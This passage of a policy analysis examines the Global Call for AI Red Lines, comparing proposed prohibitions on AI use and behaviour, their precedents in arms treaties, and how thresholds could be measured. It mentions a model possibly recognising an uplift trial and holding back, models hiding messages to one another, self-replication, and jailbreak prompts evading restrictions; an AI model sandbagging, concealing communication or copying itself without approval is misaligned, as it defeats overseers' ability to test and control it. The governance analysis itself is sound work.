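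The campaign's press release, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (Global Call for AI Red Lines, 2025), reports more than 200 people and 70 organisations as signatories. By late July 2026, more than 300 people and 90 organisations had signed. Bengio, Hinton, Yao, Xue Lan and Zeng had also signed the Beijing statement, but many of the others came from outside computer science. They include the economists Joseph Stiglitz and Daron Acemoglu, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, the actor Stephen Fry, and Ahmet Üzümcü, the former head of the body that enforces the chemical weapons ban. Former presidents of Ireland and Colombia also signed. All the heads of state and ministers in the campaign's tally are former ones, so they cannot make commitments for a government.

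Employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the call, according to AFP's *Scientists urge global AI 'red lines' as leaders gather at UN*. The signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. None of these companies signed as an organisation, though the Chinese developer Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, did.

The text they signed, *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, is about 200 words long. Most of it describes dangers, such as engineered pandemics, mass unemployment and the loss of human control. It ends with a demand for an agreement that is operational and has "robust enforcement mechanisms" within fifteen months of the launch. The text does not use the word "extinction". An organiser explains in the discussion under *Global Call for AI Red Lines Signed by Nobel Laureates*, the launch announcement on the forum LessWrong, that the word would have kept most heads of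 state and organisations from signing. The organiser adds that losing control would come before most of the worst outcomes.

The organisers invite signatures only from people and organisations "of significant standing or achievement", and they review each submission. One reader of the announcement objected that change has to come "from the streets and the homes", and the mass movement behind the nuclear taboo gives that objection some support. But the organisers wanted and got an influential coalition that diplomats would listen to.

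### Uses and behaviours

The questions and answers accompanying the Call define AI red lines as specific prohibitions on uses or behaviours "too dangerous to permit under any circumstances", which is a red line in the strict sense. The organisers warn that these answers may not capture every signatory's view. The signed text is looser, calling for AI companies to be accountable to "shared thresholds", which need not be prohibitions.

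A use line limits what people may do with AI, and a behaviour line limits what an AI system may do or be able to do. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an explainer on the OECD's AI website that supports the campaign, applies both kinds to surveillance. Under a use line, a system can be capable of monitoring a public street, but nobody may deploy it for mass surveillance. Under a behaviour line, the developer must build the system so that it will not monitor the street, even if its owner asks it to look out for burglars or rewords the request to get around its safeguards.

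The nuclear taboo is a use line in this sense. It is less useful as a guide to behaviour lines, because warheads do not make decisions. The explainer compares behaviour lines to the safeguards that prevent reactor meltdowns and plane crashes. The comparison is helpful, but reactor regulators accept an extremely small chance of failure. If a behaviour line were enforced in the same way, its wording would prohibit the behaviour outright, but regulators would still accept a small chance of it happening.

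The explainer also describes how experts can make a line precise enough to test. They first agree on what behaviour is definitely acceptable and what is definitely unacceptable, then use particular cases to narrow the grey area. Self-replication suits this method because it involves identifiable actions, but power seeking, which the Beijing statement forbids when it is "undue", suits it less well. For power seeking, the explainer suggests forbidding any action that makes a system substantially more able to achieve goals in future, but that might prohibit an assistant from installing a useful program.

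Once regulators have defined a line, the burden of proof would fall on developers, as in the Beijing roadmap. On whether developers of many current language models can meet it, the explainer says "probably they cannot." Developers can't trace why a model produces a given answer, and people keep finding new prompts that get around models' restrictions. The explainer says developers who cannot prove safety should design something else, as the builder of a nuclear plant would have to. Applied strictly, this would keep many existing chatbots off the market. Few of the signatories who work at AI companies can have expected this, since the call they signed mentions neither the burden of proof nor behaviour lines.

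Newspaper readers would also have learned little about red lines on AI behaviour, because AFP described red lines only as bans on certain uses of AI. Its examples did not include self-replication or systems that nobody can switch off.

### The examples

At launch, the organisers gave four examples of each kind of red line. By July 2026, they had added two red lines on AI use, one about children and one about persuasion, and described the cyberattack red line in more detail.

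The first red line on AI use would prohibit giving an AI system authority over nuclear launches or critical command-and-control decisions. The organisers note that the United States and China have already agreed on this principle. The line concerns who decides to launch, so a president who personally ordered a first strike would break the nuclear taboo without crossing it. The second would forbid weapons that kill people without "meaningful human control" and clear human accountability.

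The surveillance red line covers mass surveillance and social scoring (ranking citizens by their behaviour). The organisers say all 193 UNESCO members have adopted it, but the members did so in a non-binding recommendation. The impersonation red line would ban systems that lead people to believe they are talking to a human. A company could comply by disclosing that its system is an AI, so this red line is close to an ordinary labelling rule.

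The line on children bans AI-generated sexual abuse material and hidden or manipulative interactions with minors. The organisers also want impact assessments before release and monitoring afterwards, which are duties rather than prohibitions. The persuasion line applies only when a system demonstrably persuades better than human experts and someone uses it to manipulate large populations at once. It would presumably allow such a system to sell insurance to one customer at a time.

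Among the red lines on AI behaviour, the one on cyberattacks forbids the "uncontrolled release" of AI agents able to disrupt critical infrastructure. The organisers' minimum list includes tools that let novices steal passwords on a mass scale, systems that can carry out every stage of an attack on a well-defended target, and systems that find and exploit unknown software flaws faster than defenders can repair them. A developer that gave such an agent only to vetted security firms would probably not breach this line, but would breach the one in the Beijing statement.

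The weapons line forbids deploying systems that "facilitate" the development of weapons of mass destruction. It omits the Beijing statement's word "substantially", so even a chatbot that explains textbook chemistry well might violate it. The self-replication line forbids systems that can copy or significantly improve themselves without human authorisation. This is looser than the Beijing version, which also requires human assistance. Under the Call, a company could let its AI build a successor as long as someone approved.

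The remaining example, the termination principle, has no counterpart in the Beijing list. It would prohibit developing any system that people could not immediately switch off if they lost meaningful control of it. It comes from the Universal Guidelines for AI, a 2018 civil society document. One reader of the launch announcement thought it might also prohibit harmless industrial controllers designed never to turn off. Another replied that anyone can stop today's systems with a few commands or by cutting the power. That holds as long as the system runs on machines its owners control, so the termination principle depends heavily on the line against self-replication.

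Two of the Beijing lines, on power seeking and on deceiving regulators, are missing from the examples. The omission of the line on deceiving regulators is surprising because the other lines depend so much on it. Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, is also missing. When a reader asked about this, an organiser answered that the line on self-improvement was meant to stop the systems that would come before superintelligence.

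### Why the campaign endorses no line

The organisers present these as illustrations, without endorsing any. They write that the definitions will have to come from "scientific-diplomatic dialogues".

A critic who favours regulating AI found the call nearly empty. In the critic's view, it amounted to little more than asking governments to govern AI well, since nearly everyone can support red lines whose positions are unspecified. Few of the call's examples make clear what would cross the line. Someone could write a ban on AI systems that threaten many people's jobs in the same style, and the organisers would presumably oppose it. The critic also expected conflict later, when signatories discovered that they had approved very different things.

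An organiser replied that naming a particular line would probably have ended the project. The core team was unsure about the wording, and the organiser thought some versions would have done more harm than good. The organiser also pointed out that the call does rule some options out. The call is for an international agreement rather than local laws, hard prohibitions rather than tests that companies run and then ignore, and enforcement by a fixed date.

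That is a reasonable defence against the charge of emptiness, but a weaker one against the worry about confusion. The Global Call's signatories agreed that some prohibitions should be absolute before agreeing on what to prohibit, whereas the Stockholm petition's signatories knew which weapon they wanted to ban, and later arguments were about whether to ban it.

The two sides also disagreed about whether red lines need a natural focal point. The critic saw no natural place to draw a line on self-replication, because models keep getting better at the relevant tests. The organiser accepted that red lines on behaviour have a grey area but thought governments could create a threshold where none stands out. The organiser argued that regulators in aviation and nuclear power settle on a figure, such as a one in 10,000 chance of catastrophe per year, and that it would hardly matter if the figure were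 ten times higher or lower.

Tannenwald's history supports the organiser up to a point, since the nuclear line did not occur naturally either. But that line was set at zero use. If a factor of ten in a limit hardly matters, a government can always propose a looser one, and its rivals will have no obvious limit to insist on. Aircraft regulators can tolerate this because they have legal authority over airlines, but rival states have no such authority over each other.

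### Treaty, national law and inspectors

The organisers want a binding treaty that sets out a clear list of prohibitions, requires verification that outsiders can audit, and creates an independent body, appointed by the member states, to oversee it. The treaty would give every country the same rules. National governments would turn these rules into domestic law, license advanced AI systems, require safety audits and impose severe penalties.

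The organisers suggest an international body to verify compliance, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities to check that states do not divert civilian material into weapons. The AI body would write standard auditing procedures and check systems from any company or country. The organisers think the existing network of national AI safety institutes could do part of this work. Because the IAEA does not police the use of nuclear weapons, the organisers, like the Beijing scientists, have borrowed from nuclear treaties rather than from the taboo on using them.

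The organisers regard red lines as the minimum on which even rival states can agree. They defend the deadline partly by citing a 2024 Google DeepMind evaluation, in which experts forecast that AI could spread copies of itself across the internet as early as late 2025. The median forecast was 2027.

The organisers' own timetable was too slow to meet the demand. In their plan, a summit in India in February 2026 might endorse some first red lines, and a UN meeting in Geneva in July might agree on a fuller set. By the end of the year, either the General Assembly would take up a resolution inviting negotiations or a group of willing states would announce them. Even if this plan had succeeded, governments would only have been starting to negotiate a treaty when the signatories wanted an agreement in operation. The organisers therefore seem never to have expected the full demand to be met on time.

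### The precedents

To show that such agreements are possible, the organisers cited five precedents at launch: the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, the Montreal Protocol on substances that destroy the ozone layer, the UN Declaration on Human Cloning, and a treaty on protecting the high seas. They later added the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Mine Ban Treaty and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons.

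Each of these is a written document that governments negotiated and adopted. The list omits the unwritten norm against using nuclear weapons, although two of the treaties concern those weapons. The omission makes sense for a campaign with a deadline, because diplomats cannot schedule the formation of a taboo the way they can schedule a treaty conference.

The precedents also differ in how strict they are. The conventions on biological and chemical weapons, the mine ban and the 2017 nuclear treaty come closest to categorical prohibitions. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five states keep their nuclear weapons, and the Montreal Protocol phases out chemicals on a schedule. The cloning declaration is not binding, though the organisers credit it with establishing a global norm.

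As soon as the campaign began, a reader objected to its use of the Biological Weapons Convention as an example. Quoting a blog post, the reader pointed out that the convention had no verification measures and that the Soviet Union secretly expanded its weapons programme right after signing. According to the post, some Soviet biologists later said that intelligence officers had told them the Americans were probably cheating too, since a treaty without verification would otherwise be pointless. An organiser replied that the team knew this history and had included enforcement and verification in the text because of it. The team later added the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose inspectors have overseen the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared weapons. The campaign's page still presents the biological convention as a success and does not mention the Soviet programme.

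A written rule is not always stronger than an unwritten one. The Soviet Union broke the Biological Weapons Convention, which it had signed, while no government has broken the unwritten rule against nuclear attack since 1945. But the convention forbids even possessing biological weapons, and a laboratory can hide a stock of anthrax for years, whereas nobody can hide a nuclear attack. If the Soviet Union had promised only not to use germs in war, its record might look much better. AI red lines that forbid an ability that can be hidden are more like the biological convention than the nuclear taboo.

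The organisers rightly cite the mine ban and the 2017 nuclear treaty as evidence that middle powers and campaigners can produce binding law even when the largest military powers stay out. These precedents may not help much with AI. A middle power that joins the mine ban gives up its own mines, but most middle powers have no frontier AI systems to give up. A treaty without the United States and China would therefore leave out most of the developers that matter. Its members could still close their markets to systems that cross the lines, as the Beijing roadmap proposed.

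Another reader noted that governments saw the need for treaties on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons because they had real examples of the harm. The press release calls recent cases of delusion and suicide linked to AI "early glimpses" of worse to come. These cases are terrible, but they do not show what a pandemic designed with AI or a loss of control over AI would be like.

### Six domains or eight

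Since the launch, the organisers have tried to settle what the lines should cover. Within six months they had held six workshops, two in Paris and one each in New York, London, Singapore and Delhi. They report that the same six risk domains "surfaced independently" at every workshop: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks, lethal autonomous weapons, mass manipulation, and children's safety.

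The agreement is real but probably less independent than it seems, because the campaign's text and examples had covered all six domains before the first workshop, and attendees likely knew them. Two of the original examples, mass surveillance and human impersonation, did not become separate domains.

The fullest record of any workshop is The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*, which covers a closed session in London on 4 December 2025. The session was part of the Athens Roundtable, an annual conference on AI and the rule of law. It brought together 76 experts from 16 countries, including people from governments, frontier AI companies and safety institutes. The report's annex lists eight domains: the campaign's six, plus AI control of critical infrastructure, and human rights and justice. The main text has seven because it combines manipulation and children's safety.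 The Future Society's *2025 Athens Roundtable Report*, which covers the whole conference, mentions five clusters of risk, including critical infrastructure but not loss of control.

The two additional domains would extend red lines well beyond catastrophic risks. On infrastructure, participants discussed a rule that AI may recommend actions on power grids, water systems and large financial services but never execute them without a human. On justice, they discussed forbidding AI to decide criminal sentences and giving people a way to challenge any AI decision that materially affects their lives. The right to challenge a decision is valuable, but governments would have to provide it, so calling it a red line uses the term loosely.

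In the domains the lists share, the London group was often more specific than the campaign. Some participants wanted to ban models that update themselves continuously while in use, because their abilities could grow faster than people can check them. Others wanted to ban models that can hide messages to one another inside ordinary text. The Future Society stresses that these ideas had notable support but not full consensus. One objection it records is that AI already helps to build better AI, so any cut-off for self-improvement would be arbitrary. Another is that it is hard to verify that a human who approves a machine's choice of target has thought about it.

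CBRN weapons looked like the easiest domain, because treaties already forbid much of what the lines would cover. Several participants preferred to have courts and treaty bodies apply the existing conventions to AI, since a new treaty might be weaker. Less than three months after the campaign had asked for a binding international agreement, the group broadly agreed that governments should not wait for an ambitious treaty. Participants favoured smaller steps, such as conditions in public procurement, rules for particular industries and model laws that countries could adapt.

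The participants also expected to keep refining the lines, and The Future Society hopes reports of AI incidents will help adjust them. Revising limits is sensible when regulating a fast-moving technology, but it would make it harder for a line to become a taboo. People who expect a limit to change next year are likely to treat it as a technical setting.

On 24 September 2026 two of the original organisers, CeSIA and The Future Society, finally backed a particular limit. *Statement on RSI 2026* (AI Safety Connect, 2026), which they issued with AI Safety Connect, a group that runs events alongside UN meetings, asks governments to restrict recursive self-improvement (AI that improves itself) "until it can be done safely." That condition makes the limit a threshold rather than a red line. Four days later 22 organisations and nine individuals had signed. This small number is consistent with the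 fear that naming a line would deter signatories, although the statement was still very new. The statement also welcomes a declaration by more than 27 heads of state and government that AI should remain under human control, and asks all governments to open negotiations on international thresholds and on an authority able to verify them.

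## Which of the proposed lines are categorical

The organisers of the Global Call want prohibitions that hold "under any circumstances". Every line in the Beijing statement opens with "No", but the rest of the sentence often qualifies it. The nuclear taboo concerns one recognisable act, which it forbids in any amount and for any purpose except retaliation or last resort. Few of the proposed AI lines are as strict about both amount and purpose.

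The table below shows whether the published wording of each line has these two features. The 2024 IDAIS statement and the 2025 *Global Call for AI Red Lines* both have lines on weapons, cyberattacks and replication. Only the IDAIS statement covers power seeking and the deception of regulators. The remaining lines are examples from the *Global Call*. Some of the verdicts are debatable, especially the partial ones.

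| Line | One recognisable act | Any amount | Any purpose | Comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI control of nuclear launch | Yes | Yes | Yes | Closest to categorical, though people could argue about which command decisions are "critical" |
| AI-generated sexual abuse images of children | Yes | Yes | Yes | Extends a much older prohibition to a new tool |
| Undisclosed impersonation of a human | Mostly | Yes | Yes | The same conversation is acceptable if the system discloses that it is an AI |
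| Lethal autonomous weapons | Partly | Yes | Yes | "Meaningful" human control comes in degrees |
| Systems that nobody can switch off | Partly | Yes | Yes | Describes a property of a system, which testers have to infer |
| Mass surveillance and social scoring | Partly | No | Yes | One camera is not "mass" surveillance |
| Help with weapons of mass destruction | No | Disputed | Yes | The 2024 wording has "substantially" and the 2025 wording drops it |
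| Cyberattacks | Partly | No | Partly | The 2024 wording covers "serious" losses, the 2025 wording "uncontrolled release" |
| Replication and self-improvement | Copying yes, improvement no | Partly | No | Human approval makes the act acceptable |
| Deceiving designers or regulators | No | No | Yes | An occasional deception is not "consistent" |
| Superhuman persuasion | No | No | No | Needs better-than-expert skill, a large audience and manipulation |
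| Power seeking | No | No | No | Everything depends on "unduly" |

The lines on nuclear launch and abuse images are the most categorical. Both concern AI's role in something that people already abhorred, and much of their clarity comes from the older prohibition.

The nuclear launch line is even stricter than the nuclear taboo in one respect. The taboo covers only first use, so a government would not break it by programming a computer to retaliate after its leaders were dead. Doing so would break the launch line, even if the computer controlled only one warhead.

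AI systems that only advise on a nuclear launch are harder to classify. A president who has a few minutes to decide, and only an AI system's reading of the radar to go on, still holds the launch authority on paper. Participants in the London session that The Future Society reported on worried about AI that influences launch decisions as well as AI that makes them. The line they discussed would ban any system with "the capability to autonomously execute or trigger a nuclear launch". It would not cover systems that only advise, but it is fairly easy to apply, because the capability depends on whether engineers have connected the system to the launch controls and hardly at all on how intelligent it is.

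### Words of degree

Four of the five Beijing lines contain a qualifier ("unduly", "substantially", "serious" or "consistently") that permits some of what they would otherwise forbid. The World Economic Forum (2025) says that a red line should ideally be well defined and measurable, and that violations should be obviously unacceptable. Regulators could make "serious" measurable by setting a dollar threshold, but it would not be obvious why a loss just over the threshold is unacceptable when one just under it is allowed.

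Suppose the line were set at one billion dollars of damage, a figure that California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, uses in defining catastrophic risk. A system whose worst attack would cost a hospital group 900 million dollars would stay within the line, though hardly anyone would call it safe. The loss also depends on the victim. The same attack might disrupt a firm with good backups for an afternoon and bankrupt one without them, so a tester who examines only the AI system cannot tell which side of the line it is on.

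A limit on each attack also misses small attacks that add up. The FBI received 859,532 complaints of internet crime in 2024, with reported losses of 16.6 billion dollars, or about 19,000 dollars per complaint. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) estimate that phishing, email fraud and ordinary malware account for about 73 percent of the harm a highly capable model might add to cybercrime if anyone could use it. They admit that this share follows from their modelling choices, so it is weak evidence about the real proportion. But a line drawn at serious attacks would permit a system that steals 900 dollars from each of a million people, unless regulators counted the thefts together.

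The persuasion line has the same problem twice, since it requires both superhuman skill and a large audience. A system slightly less persuasive than the best human experts could change far more votes by talking to a hundred million voters than a system slightly more persuasive than those experts could by talking to a thousand. Regulators would also have to decide who the experts are and whether to measure changed opinions, votes or donations. The London participants suggested trials that compare people working alone, people working with AI, and AI working alone. They could not agree on what counts as "material" manipulation, and several feared that waiting for "quantifiable evidence" would mean never acting.

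They also identified hidden loyalty, where a developer secretly builds a system to serve the company's interests over the user's. This feature doesn't depend on how persuasive the system is. A chatbot that covertly steers users towards its maker's preferred candidate would have it even if it persuaded few of them. A ban on hidden loyalty would be much closer to categorical than the published line, though proving a breach would probably require access to the developer's records.

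Some lines can easily be stated without degree words. Stuart Russell, one of the scientists who convened IDAIS, did this when he told reporters, according to China Daily, that people don't want AI systems to "break into other computer systems" or to advise terrorists on building biological weapons. His rule about hacking is clearer than the Beijing one, but it would also stop a security firm from using AI to attack a bank's network at the bank's request. Adding "without the owner's permission" would solve that problem by making the rule depend on consent.

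### Whose consent

The Beijing line on replication forbids a system to copy itself "without explicit human approval and assistance", so the same copying is allowed if a human approves and assists it. The nuclear taboo has no such exception, because a president's approval does not make a first strike acceptable.

A prohibition can include a consent clause without being weakened, particularly when the person consenting bears the risk. Cutting a person open is a serious assault unless they have agreed to surgery, yet people still regard assault as flatly wrong. The Beijing statement does not say whose approval an AI system needs to copy itself. In practice, approval would usually come from the developer, so the clause works more like a licence that a company issues to itself. The developer gains if the copying goes well, but most of the people who would suffer if it went badly have no say.

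*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an explainer on the OECD's website, includes a similar condition in its line on biological weapons. The line would stop AI systems from giving an "unauthorised user" detailed, actionable help with real weapons processes. A vaccine laboratory could presumably obtain authorisation. This exception is sensible, since defensive research needs some of the same knowledge, but with it the rule doesn't cover every purpose.

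Whether impersonation breaches the Global Call's line depends on whether the other person knows they are dealing with an AI. A company that has an AI system phone a pensioner in her grandson's voice breaches the line with one call, whatever its reason, unless the system says at the start that it is an AI. This exception protects the person the call would otherwise deceive, so it is closer to the patient's consent than to the developer's licence. The explainer's version has no exception and bars a system from ever claiming to be a real person or suggesting that it has a physical presence. This is more categorical but probably too strict, since it would forbid a chatbot from playing a detective for a user who had asked for a detective story.

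The Global Call's version still leaves some cases open. A company might disclose the AI on page 40 of its terms of service, or an assistant might answer its owner's email under the owner's name. Regulators could settle most of these cases by listing examples, because the disputes are about what counts as disclosure, not how much deception to allow.

### Abilities that only tests reveal

Several of the proposed lines forbid an ability, which can mean either access or skill. An inspector can check whether a system has access to launch controls, for example, by examining the wiring, but testers have to infer skill from how often a system succeeds.

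Anterola and colleagues collect results from Britain's AI Security Institute, which tested models on a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to attack from start to finish. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, averaged 16 steps and never finished in ten attempts. In April, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 averaged 22 steps and finished twice in ten attempts. Anthropic's Mythos Preview also averaged 22 steps. It finished three times in ten attempts according to one report, and six in a later evaluation. Nobody can tell from these figures alone when a model became "able" to carry out the attack.

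The answer also depends on how many attempts the testers allow and how much text the model may produce while working. A model that succeeds in one attempt out of twenty, on average, will fail ten attempts in a row about 60 percent of the time, and would then seem incapable. With a hundred attempts, it would almost certainly succeed at least once. Raising the text limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) improved results by as much as 59 percent, and the researchers saw no sign of a plateau.

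A system can also have a dangerous ability without causing harm. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, argue that abilities are sources of risk, and that the risk depends on who uses a system and how well the targets defend themselves. They consider benchmarks most useful for showing whether an ability exists, and much less useful for showing how likely or damaging its use would be. A government that forbids an ability therefore forbids some systems that would never have hurt anyone. The ban on using nuclear weapons also covers some harmless cases, but everyone can at least see what it covers.

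Acts are easier to recognise, because an attempt to copy a program to another machine leaves a record and nobody has to estimate a success rate. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) quotes Russell's view that it is important to forbid attempts, "successful or otherwise", because they indicate unacceptable intent. Intent is harder to judge in a machine, but the rule could forbid attempts regardless of intent.

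### Four models and a weapon designer

The Beijing line on weapons combines a degree word with an ability, since it forbids AI that "substantially" increases what a weapon designer can do. Suppose a person with a science degree wants to make a biological weapon and, for simplicity, that this takes three stages: planning, making the agent and releasing it. Every stage has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the three chances. The figures below are invented.

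| Help available | Planning | Making | Releasing | Overall chance | Compared with no AI | Compared with previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 50% | 2% | 10% | 0.10% | – | – |
| Model A | 90% | 2% | 10% | 0.18% | 1.8 times | 1.8 times |
| Model B | 95% | 2% | 10% | 0.19% | 1.9 times | 1.06 times |
| Model C | 95% | 3% | 10% | 0.285% | 2.85 times | 1.5 times |
| Model D | 95% | 4% | 10% | 0.38% | 3.8 times | 1.33 times |

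If any help counts, Model A crosses the line, but a good library would too. If "substantially" means doubling the designer's chances compared with no AI, Model C crosses it. If it means doubling them compared with the model already on the market, no model does, even though Model D makes the designer almost four times as likely to succeed as at the start. Someone who cares about the absolute chance could call even Model D harmless, because the designer still fails more than 99 times in 100. The word "substantially" fits all these readings. A developer would prefer the comparison with the previous model, which would let the industry go from Model A to Model D without anyone crossing the line.

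A fixed starting point prevents this drift. OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical weapons compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021. Jackson and colleagues expect this comparison to become harder as AI becomes part of ordinary work, because it will be difficult to know what attackers could have done without AI. They expect that researchers may have to recruit people for controlled trials.

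The stage at which a model helps also matters. Model C adds one percentage point at the making stage and raises the overall chance by half, while Model B adds five points at the planning stage and barely changes the overall chance. Anterola and colleagues think something similar is true of real models. Using a fuller version with six stages, they find that help with planning is close to its limit, while physical work and practical laboratory skill still hold attackers back. They warn that automated laboratories and biological design tools are weakening these barriers. Multiplying the chances of success at each stage can also understate the danger, because an attacker may have several ways to complete a stage. For example, if there are two independent ways to obtain a germ, each with a 10 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 19 percent.

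Real measurements are less clear-cut. Uplift studies measure a model's help by comparing how well people do with and without it. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests that these studies are common for weapons because nobody has reliable estimates of the risk of such rare disasters. In 2024 a RAND study found no statistically significant difference between attack plans that people made with AI and those they made with the internet alone. Anthropic later set a threshold of 2 times uplift, then ran trials with experts and scored the protocols they produced. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, scored 1.82 times, and Claude Opus 4.5, released in November, scored 1.97. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5 and found that it made more critical errors.

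If the red line had been at 2, Opus 4.5 would have been 0.03 below it. But the trials were small and Anthropic gave no margins of error, so Anterola and colleagues doubt that anyone can distinguish either the approach to 2 or the later dip from chance. They add that Opus 4.6 may have recognised the trial and held back, which the Beijing deception line would forbid if it happened consistently. So no one can say whether this sequence of models crossed the line, or at which step.

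Anthropic's own wording had the same problem. Its policy has a threshold for models that "significantly help" groups such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing to create weapons that could do far more harm than past catastrophes. According to Anterola and colleagues, Anthropic conceded in April 2026 that Claude Opus 4.7 and "many models already" give significant help if the words are taken literally. It called this "a very literal reading" that doesn't match the risks it had in mind, concluded that Opus 4.7 had not passed the threshold, and said it would probably revise the wording. Anthropic may well be right about the danger, but a government that exploded a nuclear weapon over a city could not use a similar argument to deny that it had broken the taboo.

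### The precedent of chemical and biological weapons

People also created the line between nuclear and conventional weapons, as Tannenwald insists, and supporters of the AI lines can reasonably hope to do the same. But they have less to build on, because a nuclear explosion differs physically from any other and an engineer can say which kind a warhead produces. Anti-nuclear campaigners had to persuade the world that this difference mattered, but they did not have to invent it. No similar difference separates a model that makes weapon designers 1.9 times as effective from one that makes them 2.1 times as effective.

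Chemical weapons law is a better precedent because it does not depend on a physical boundary. Chlorine disinfects drinking water, but it also killed soldiers at Ypres in 1915. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 therefore allows chlorine for permitted purposes, such as industry or medicine. Under its general-purpose criterion, any toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless the owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds types and quantities that fit that purpose. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 treats germs and toxins in much the same way. The chemical convention also allows police to use tear gas on rioters but bans its use as a method of warfare.

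Yet members of both conventions promise never to develop or possess these weapons in any circumstances. Jackson and colleagues group the two regimes with the ban on anti-personnel landmines, as cases where the law treats a risk as intolerable instead of trying to manage it. The flexible definition does not seem to have weakened the stigma. When international investigators blamed the Syrian air force for a chlorine attack on the town of Douma in 2018, Syria and its ally Russia denied that the attack took place, rather than arguing that chlorine is a legal chemical.

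This precedent shows that a categorical ban can mention purposes or quantities, but it gives less support to the AI lines as worded. Under the conventions, quantity is mainly evidence of purpose, since medical research doesn't need a warehouse of ricin. Once the purpose is hostile, no amount is permitted, and a single shell is a breach. The words "substantially" and "serious" in the AI lines permit some of the harm itself. If a chemical convention were worded like the Beijing weapons line, it would forbid only shells that substantially improved an army's ability to gas people.

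The general-purpose criterion also requires someone whose purpose a court can judge. A state that fills shells with chlorine clearly has a purpose. A chatbot may give the same paragraph on growing bacteria to a brewer, a vaccine maker and a terrorist, and its developer intends none of what they do with it. The criterion therefore suits use lines much better than behaviour lines. The stigma against gas is also older than the definition in the chemical convention. Governments banned gas warfare in the Geneva Protocol of 1925, while memories of the trenches were fresh, and agreed on the convention almost seventy years later.

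A rule that nobody may use AI to develop a chemical or biological weapon would need no word of degree, and it would draw on existing revulsion at such weapons. The lines on persuasion and power seeking have no comparable history. The Global Call's organisers report that the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons began listing possible misuses of AI in March 2026, and they suggest that such work could form the basis of red lines.

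The Chemical Weapons Convention also supplements its absolute ban with numerical limits. A member may hold no more than one tonne in total of the most dangerous listed chemicals, for purposes such as research and protection. The limit helps inspectors notice a hidden weapons programme, but a state that made a weapon from a few grams would still break the convention. An AI agreement could use numerical limits in the same way, as long as they supplemented an unconditional rule.

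### Turning phrases into measurements

Developers have so far put few numbers in their own limits. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Anthropic's policy a score of 25 percent for how well it defined its thresholds quantitatively. Only a threshold on AI research was reasonably precise, and Anthropic had not said how it would measure that threshold. Jackson and colleagues similarly object that the phrase "meaningful uplift" identifies a real danger but gives regulators no quantity to enforce consistently.

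Anterola and colleagues, one of whom works at CeSIA, an organiser of the Global Call, propose measuring both weapons and cyberattacks by expected harm. For each kind of attack, they multiply the number of attempts a year by the chance of success and the harm each success does. They calculate this with and without AI, and the difference is the harm that AI adds. They estimate that a publicly available model as capable as Mythos Preview would add roughly 68 billion dollars a year in harm from cyberattacks. To bring this below one billion, a developer would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5 percent of what public release would give them. They describe these figures as illustrations based on their own assumptions. If the method is right, the same model can be unacceptable when released publicly and acceptable when used only inside one company, whereas the Beijing cyberattack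 line forbids it in both cases.

Their trigger for cyber safeguards applies as soon as a model completes the whole 32-step attack, under fixed conditions and with a budget of 100 million tokens, and does not rely on the dollar figures. They chose this point because no model released before 2026 had finished the attack, and because a boundary between none and some is harder to dispute than a success rate such as 5 percent. This is close to Schelling's argument for a ban on all nuclear use. But a score of zero depends on the test, since a model that never finishes with 100 million tokens may finish with more.

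They also try to prevent a single lucky run from deciding the result by requiring the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero. With the interval they chose, a single success always meets that requirement, so it has no effect. One success in the agreed number of attempts is still a clear rule, and probably the closest to "none" that anyone has proposed for an AI skill. It is a threshold, though, because crossing it would lead to stronger safeguards rather than a ban.

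The paper does not set a comparable limit for biology, because no existing test covers the whole path to a weapon, leaves room for better models to score higher, and has the confidence of several developers. Researchers also have almost no record of sophisticated modern attacks against which to check their estimates. The paper describes only what a future limit might look like. It would apply when simulations showed an attacker's chances rising by more than a set amount, perhaps doubling, and the increase came from the stages that now hold attackers back. Experts have not yet produced the estimates this would require.

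*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) instead uses Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of linked causes with a probability for each link. A regulator could enter new evidence about a model or its targets' defences and see how the chance of unacceptable harm changes. A high enough chance would trigger an audit or a pause. Jackson and colleagues point out that standard networks cannot represent feedback, such as attackers changing their methods after defenders respond, and that experts must estimate many of the probabilities from very little data.

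This work makes limits easier to test, but a measurable limit need not be categorical, as the blood-alcohol limit for drivers shows. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports one researcher's view that the more concrete a red line becomes, the less it has to do with the risk that prompted it. Jackson and colleagues describe a proposal to use firm guarantees for a few events that are unacceptable in any amount and probabilities for everything else. Of the lines in the table, those on nuclear launch and abuse images already fit the first group. The weapons line could also fit if it were defined by purpose.

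## Autonomous replication and self-improvement as the hardest case

Copying looks like the easiest of the forbidden abilities to check, because a working copy either runs on a second machine or it doesn't. In December 2024 a team at Fudan University in Shanghai announced that two AI systems had already crossed this line. Whether the team was right depends on what the line forbids. It could forbid any of these:

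- An AI system can copy itself in a test when a person tells it to.
- It copies itself in a test although nobody told it to.
- It copies itself onto real networks and the copies survive there.
- It copies itself against the wishes of the people who operate it.

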